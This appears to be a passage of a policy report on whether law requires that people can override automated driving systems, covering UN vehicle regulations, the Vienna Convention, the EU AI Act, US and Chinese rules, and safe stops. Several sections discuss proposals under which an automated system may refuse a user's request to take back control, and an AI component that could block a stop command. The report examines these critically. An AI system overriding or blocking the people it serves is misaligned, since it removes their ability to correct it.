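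The higher level is justified because the failure is more dangerous when nobody can correct it. It would be unreasonable only if the car could deal with the failure another way and the rating did not account for that. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid also argue that automation challenges the role of human control as the main defence against hazards, and they extend the idea of controllability to highly automated driving.

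Shinde and colleagues, three of whom work for the driverless truck developer Torc Robotics, propose a way to give that credit. They grade transferability, the car's ability to switch to a fallback in time, from T0 for a seamless switch to T3 for no workable fallback. Each grade applies to a stated fault and stated driving conditions, and depends on the lower confidence bound of the success rate in fault-injection tests, simulation or field data. They reject any grade that omits the sample size or the definition of failure.

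The arithmetic is the same as for drivers, but the tests cost much less. A simulator can plausibly run the 2,995 trials, all successful, needed to show a 99.9% success rate. However, runs of one program in nearly identical scenes are not as independent as trials with different drivers, so the scenes have to vary as much as real roads do.

Shinde and colleagues also compare the class that engineers claim from the design with the class that the tests support. For example, a truck's fallback may be designed to reach the hard shoulder reliably, which would be T1. If roadworks close the shoulder and the truck can only stop in its lane, the evidence may support only T2 there. The manufacturer must then qualify the claim, test further or keep the truck away from such roadworks. The proposal sets no percentages for the boundaries between the classes, so analysts could disagree about T1 and T2 as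 easily as they now disagree about C1 and C2.

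## Does the law require that a person can override the system?

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that sets common traffic rules for most of Europe and many other countries, assumes that every car has a human driver. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and Article 8(5) requires the driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. Article 13 adds that drivers must have their vehicle under control in all circumstances. The original text doesn't mention overriding because cars in 1968 had almost no automated systems to override.

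Paragraph 5bis of Article 8 of the Convention, in force since March 2016, covers systems that influence how a vehicle is driven. Such a system is compatible with the driver's duties if it conforms to the international technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. A pedal-error system that resists the accelerator can therefore be lawful under the Convention without an override, as long as it meets those UN regulations. The Convention requires an override or an off switch only for systems that don't conform to the regulations, and otherwise leaves the question to the regulations.

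Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on how such vehicles operate. It doesn't require that a person can override the system. The article applies only in the country whose rules the system meets, so a driverless car that is legal in Germany can't drive itself into France unless French law also allows it.

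### Driver assistance

For Level 2 systems, the technical rules still require that the driver can override the system. Under United Nations Regulation 171, only the driver is in charge of the vehicle, and the system must assist "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time". The regulation defines a driver override as any action that temporarily intervenes in the assistance through the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering, so the gear selector is also a means of override. The 50 N limit on steering effort and the rules for resuming after a pedal input make this right testable.

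The regulation also relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate for system manoeuvres that may not follow every country's traffic rules. If the car begins an illegal turn, for example, the driver is supposed to stop it.

The changes that the UN working party endorsed in January 2026 keep the override but make drivers more dependent on it. Previously, a driver could prevent unwanted overtaking by not confirming it. When the system starts overtaking itself, the driver has to notice, judge the manoeuvre and intervene. On roads other than motorways, including city streets, the driver's hands must stay on the wheel, according to ETSC.

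ETSC objects that the driver remains fully legally responsible while the car does more of the driving, and that people are bad at supervising a machine for long periods. It also wants an EU road safety agency to investigate crashes, since Europe has no central crash reporting like NHTSA's in the United States. The introduction to Regulation 171 acknowledges ETSC's point that monitoring can't directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road.

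Supporters reply that strict driver monitoring makes up for the greater assistance. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW made this argument when it defended its approval of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a similar system. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. It concludes that continuous driver monitoring makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. Nearly 40,000 cars had since covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

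The road record is encouraging but short, at about 600 km per car. At roughly the Dutch average of five deaths per billion kilometres, the expected number of deaths over the cars' combined distance is 0.12. A system five times as dangerous would still have a 55% chance of causing none. RDW also doesn't define what counts as a relevant incident. Its tests are stronger evidence, but the comparison with other assistance systems doesn't show that drivers can override this one in time.

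The Dutch approval could change the rules for everyone. If EU countries authorise the system, the European Commission must propose matching amendments to Regulation 171, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) had expected the vote on authorisation in October, but ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, says it may take place on 15 December.

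### Automated driving with and without a fallback user

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for two parallel sets of rules on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. Both cover Levels 3 to 5 and rest on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft of the global regulation set no quantitative performance requirements. A manufacturer therefore has to justify its own design for user control, whereas Regulation 171 sets a force limit in newtons.

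The rules divide automated driving features into two classes. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that an ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user, a person who takes over when the system requests it. The system must check that this person is ready before it transfers control. An ADSF-2 feature needs no fallback user. If a fallback user doesn't respond, or there is none, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", usually a safe stop.

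The class applies to each feature rather than the whole car, so a private car could have an ADSF-2 feature for motorways and a steering wheel for other roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal clarifying that both classes must meet the same standards for stopping. When a vehicle leaves the conditions its system is designed for, features of either class must aim to stop it in a safe place and obey the traffic rules.

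For these features, manual controls can even count as a hazard. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), another law firm's summary of the drafts, lists disabling manual controls while the system is active as an example of a safeguard against foreseeable misuse. Regulation 171 would prohibit the same design.

The two instruments differ in legal force. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU and Japan, recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It isn't in force yet; United Nations (2026) gave formal notice of the draft on 30 July 2026. The regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day unless more than one-fifth of the agreement's parties object within six months. The earliest likely date is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*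 gave an expected date of about a month after the vote. The regulation won't bind countries that object or that give notice that they won't apply it when it enters into force.

Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States and China. It does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start that process, and to notify the UN forum if it decides it cannot adopt the rules.

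### What happens when the user wants control back

Turning the system off is a procedure in the new rules, with a start, a period for the transition and an end. The text leaves it unclear whether the system must begin that procedure every time a user asks. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed a series of changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises:

- An ADSF-2 feature would start the procedure only if it judged the user available to drive.
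- The system would give up control gradually as the user took over, and could take some or all of it back if the vehicle began to respond unsafely.
- If the user was not suitably engaged when the time ran out, the system would make a safe stop. If the user had asked for control, it could carry on driving instead.
- The user would have to be in a position to operate the controls, which would replace the present requirement of touching the steering wheel.

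Under these proposals, a user's input is a request that the system may refuse. Refusal makes sense when a passenger wakes up and grabs the wheel, but it is more dangerous when an alert user has seen something the system hasn't. As with suppressed steering inputs under Regulation 157, the proposals would be safer if they required independent evidence of danger.

It is also unsettled whether an automated system may hand over to an assistance system. In December 2025, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed allowing this in a document listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Lane centring could then stay on for the first seconds, sparing the driver an abrupt change to fully manual driving. But a driver who feels the wheel still moving may believe the car is still responsible for watching the road. UN Regulation 157 forbids such an automatic change for Level 3 lane keeping, and keeping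 that ban would be safer until studies show that drivers notice the difference.

The UN group has listed both questions for a second phase of work. The phase's first meeting is in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and the group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. A guidance document on the existing text could come sooner. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date.

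### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a general duty to let people override AI systems. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to an AI component that steers or brakes a car. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain older sector laws, including the EU's type-approval laws for vehicles, from most of the Act's requirements. Articles 107 and 109 require the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules under the type-approval laws. A manufacturer that sells a car without an override may therefore break the type-approval rules, but not Article 14.

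Under the timetable adopted in 2024, most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, and the high-risk rules for AI in products apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the product rules to August 2028 at the latest. The delay matters little for cars, because Article 14 would still apply to them only through type approval.

In the EU, for example, type approval for automated valet parking requires that a person can override or deactivate the system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h, and lifts the earlier limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year for them. The approval tests must demonstrate that a person can intervene from outside the car, and that someone inside can do so with the driving controls. After an intervention from inside, however, the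 driving continues "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer", so the manufacturer chooses much of the effect that the law requires the intervention to have.

### Cars without a steering wheel or pedals

Older vehicle rules assume that a car has manual controls, often only because a test involves pressing a pedal. Along with the new regulations, the UN forum amended about 90 existing ones so that they still work for automated vehicles, including those without traditional driver controls. A related proposal on file at GlobalAutoRegs specifies how to activate a vehicle that has no manual controls during speed-limiter tests.

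The United States isn't a party to the Vienna Convention, and no federal safety standard deals specifically with automated driving or requires a human override of it. Some standards have required manual controls indirectly. The braking standard for cars, for example, requires service brakes operated by a foot control. In 2022 NHTSA amended its crash protection standards so that vehicles without a steering wheel could meet them. A manufacturer can also apply to exempt a limited number of vehicles.

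US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, whereas European authorities approve vehicles before sale. Tesla's Cybercab could therefore enter commercial service before NHTSA had audited its certification. Self-certification lets new designs reach the road sooner, but the regulator may find out only afterwards that a required control is missing.

The new UN rules are unlikely to change US law soon. According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy the global regulation into its own law, because US standards must be specific and objective. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on remote assistance and driverless deployment, and is taking comments until July 2027.

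China isn't a party to the Vienna Convention either, but it helped to lead the UN work. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) lists China among the markets that endorsed the global regulation. In January 2026 China's representative said the country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

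Shenzhen's 2022 regulations on intelligent connected vehicles require conditionally and highly automated cars to have a manual driving mode, the controls for it and a driver. Fully automated cars need none of these, but without a driver they may use only the areas and roads that the traffic police designate. The need for an override therefore depends on the level of automation, much as it depends on the fallback user under the UN rules.

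### Can a safe stop replace the override?

The law now gives different answers for different systems:

| System | Can a person override it? | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance under Regulation 171 | Yes, at any time | Warnings, then a stop if the driver stays unresponsive |
| Level 3 lane keeping under Regulation 157 | Yes, with exceptions for imminent collisions and severe failures | Minimum risk manoeuvre |
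| ADSF-1 under Regulation 185 | The fallback user can take over through the deactivation procedure | Safe stop |
| ADSF-2 under Regulation 185 | Not necessarily, as the car may have no manual controls | Safe stop |
| Valet parking in the EU | Yes, from inside and outside, with effects that the manufacturer partly decides | The car parks, or stops if something goes wrong |

The main argument for the change is that the person inside may be a poor backup. Passengers in a driverless taxi may be asleep, drunk, blind or too young to drive. Even licensed drivers often take over badly after a few minutes of reading. Requiring a qualified driver who can override the system would also exclude many of the people who would benefit most from the car.

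Manual controls can cause more crashes than they prevent. Suppose that over 100 million kilometres a system makes 10 errors that would each cause a crash, and passengers with a steering wheel correct a fifth of them, preventing 2 crashes. If passengers also grab the wheel needlessly 100 times and 5% of those attempts end in a crash, they cause 5. With 50 system errors, they would prevent 10 crashes and still cause 5. The case for manual controls therefore weakens as the system improves, but regulators need to know the error rate before they can rely on this argument.

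The strongest objection is that a safe stop usually depends on the system detecting that it needs one. In the Mountain View crash, nothing would have triggered the AI component to stop, and the Cruise car in San Francisco stopped but then moved off again. The UN group has postponed deciding how to treat a collision caused partly by where an automated vehicle stopped.

The safe stop is therefore a good replacement for a driver who fails to respond, but it can't do much for a person who has noticed an error that the system missed. A stop command could fill much of this gap without giving passengers a steering wheel. It needs no driving skill, and a needless stop is usually less dangerous than a needless swerve. California's power to immobilise a driverless vehicle remotely and Germany's technical supervisor are existing examples of this approach. Every country that drops the requirement for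 manual controls could reasonably require at least such a command and ensure that the AI component can't block it just because it detects no danger.
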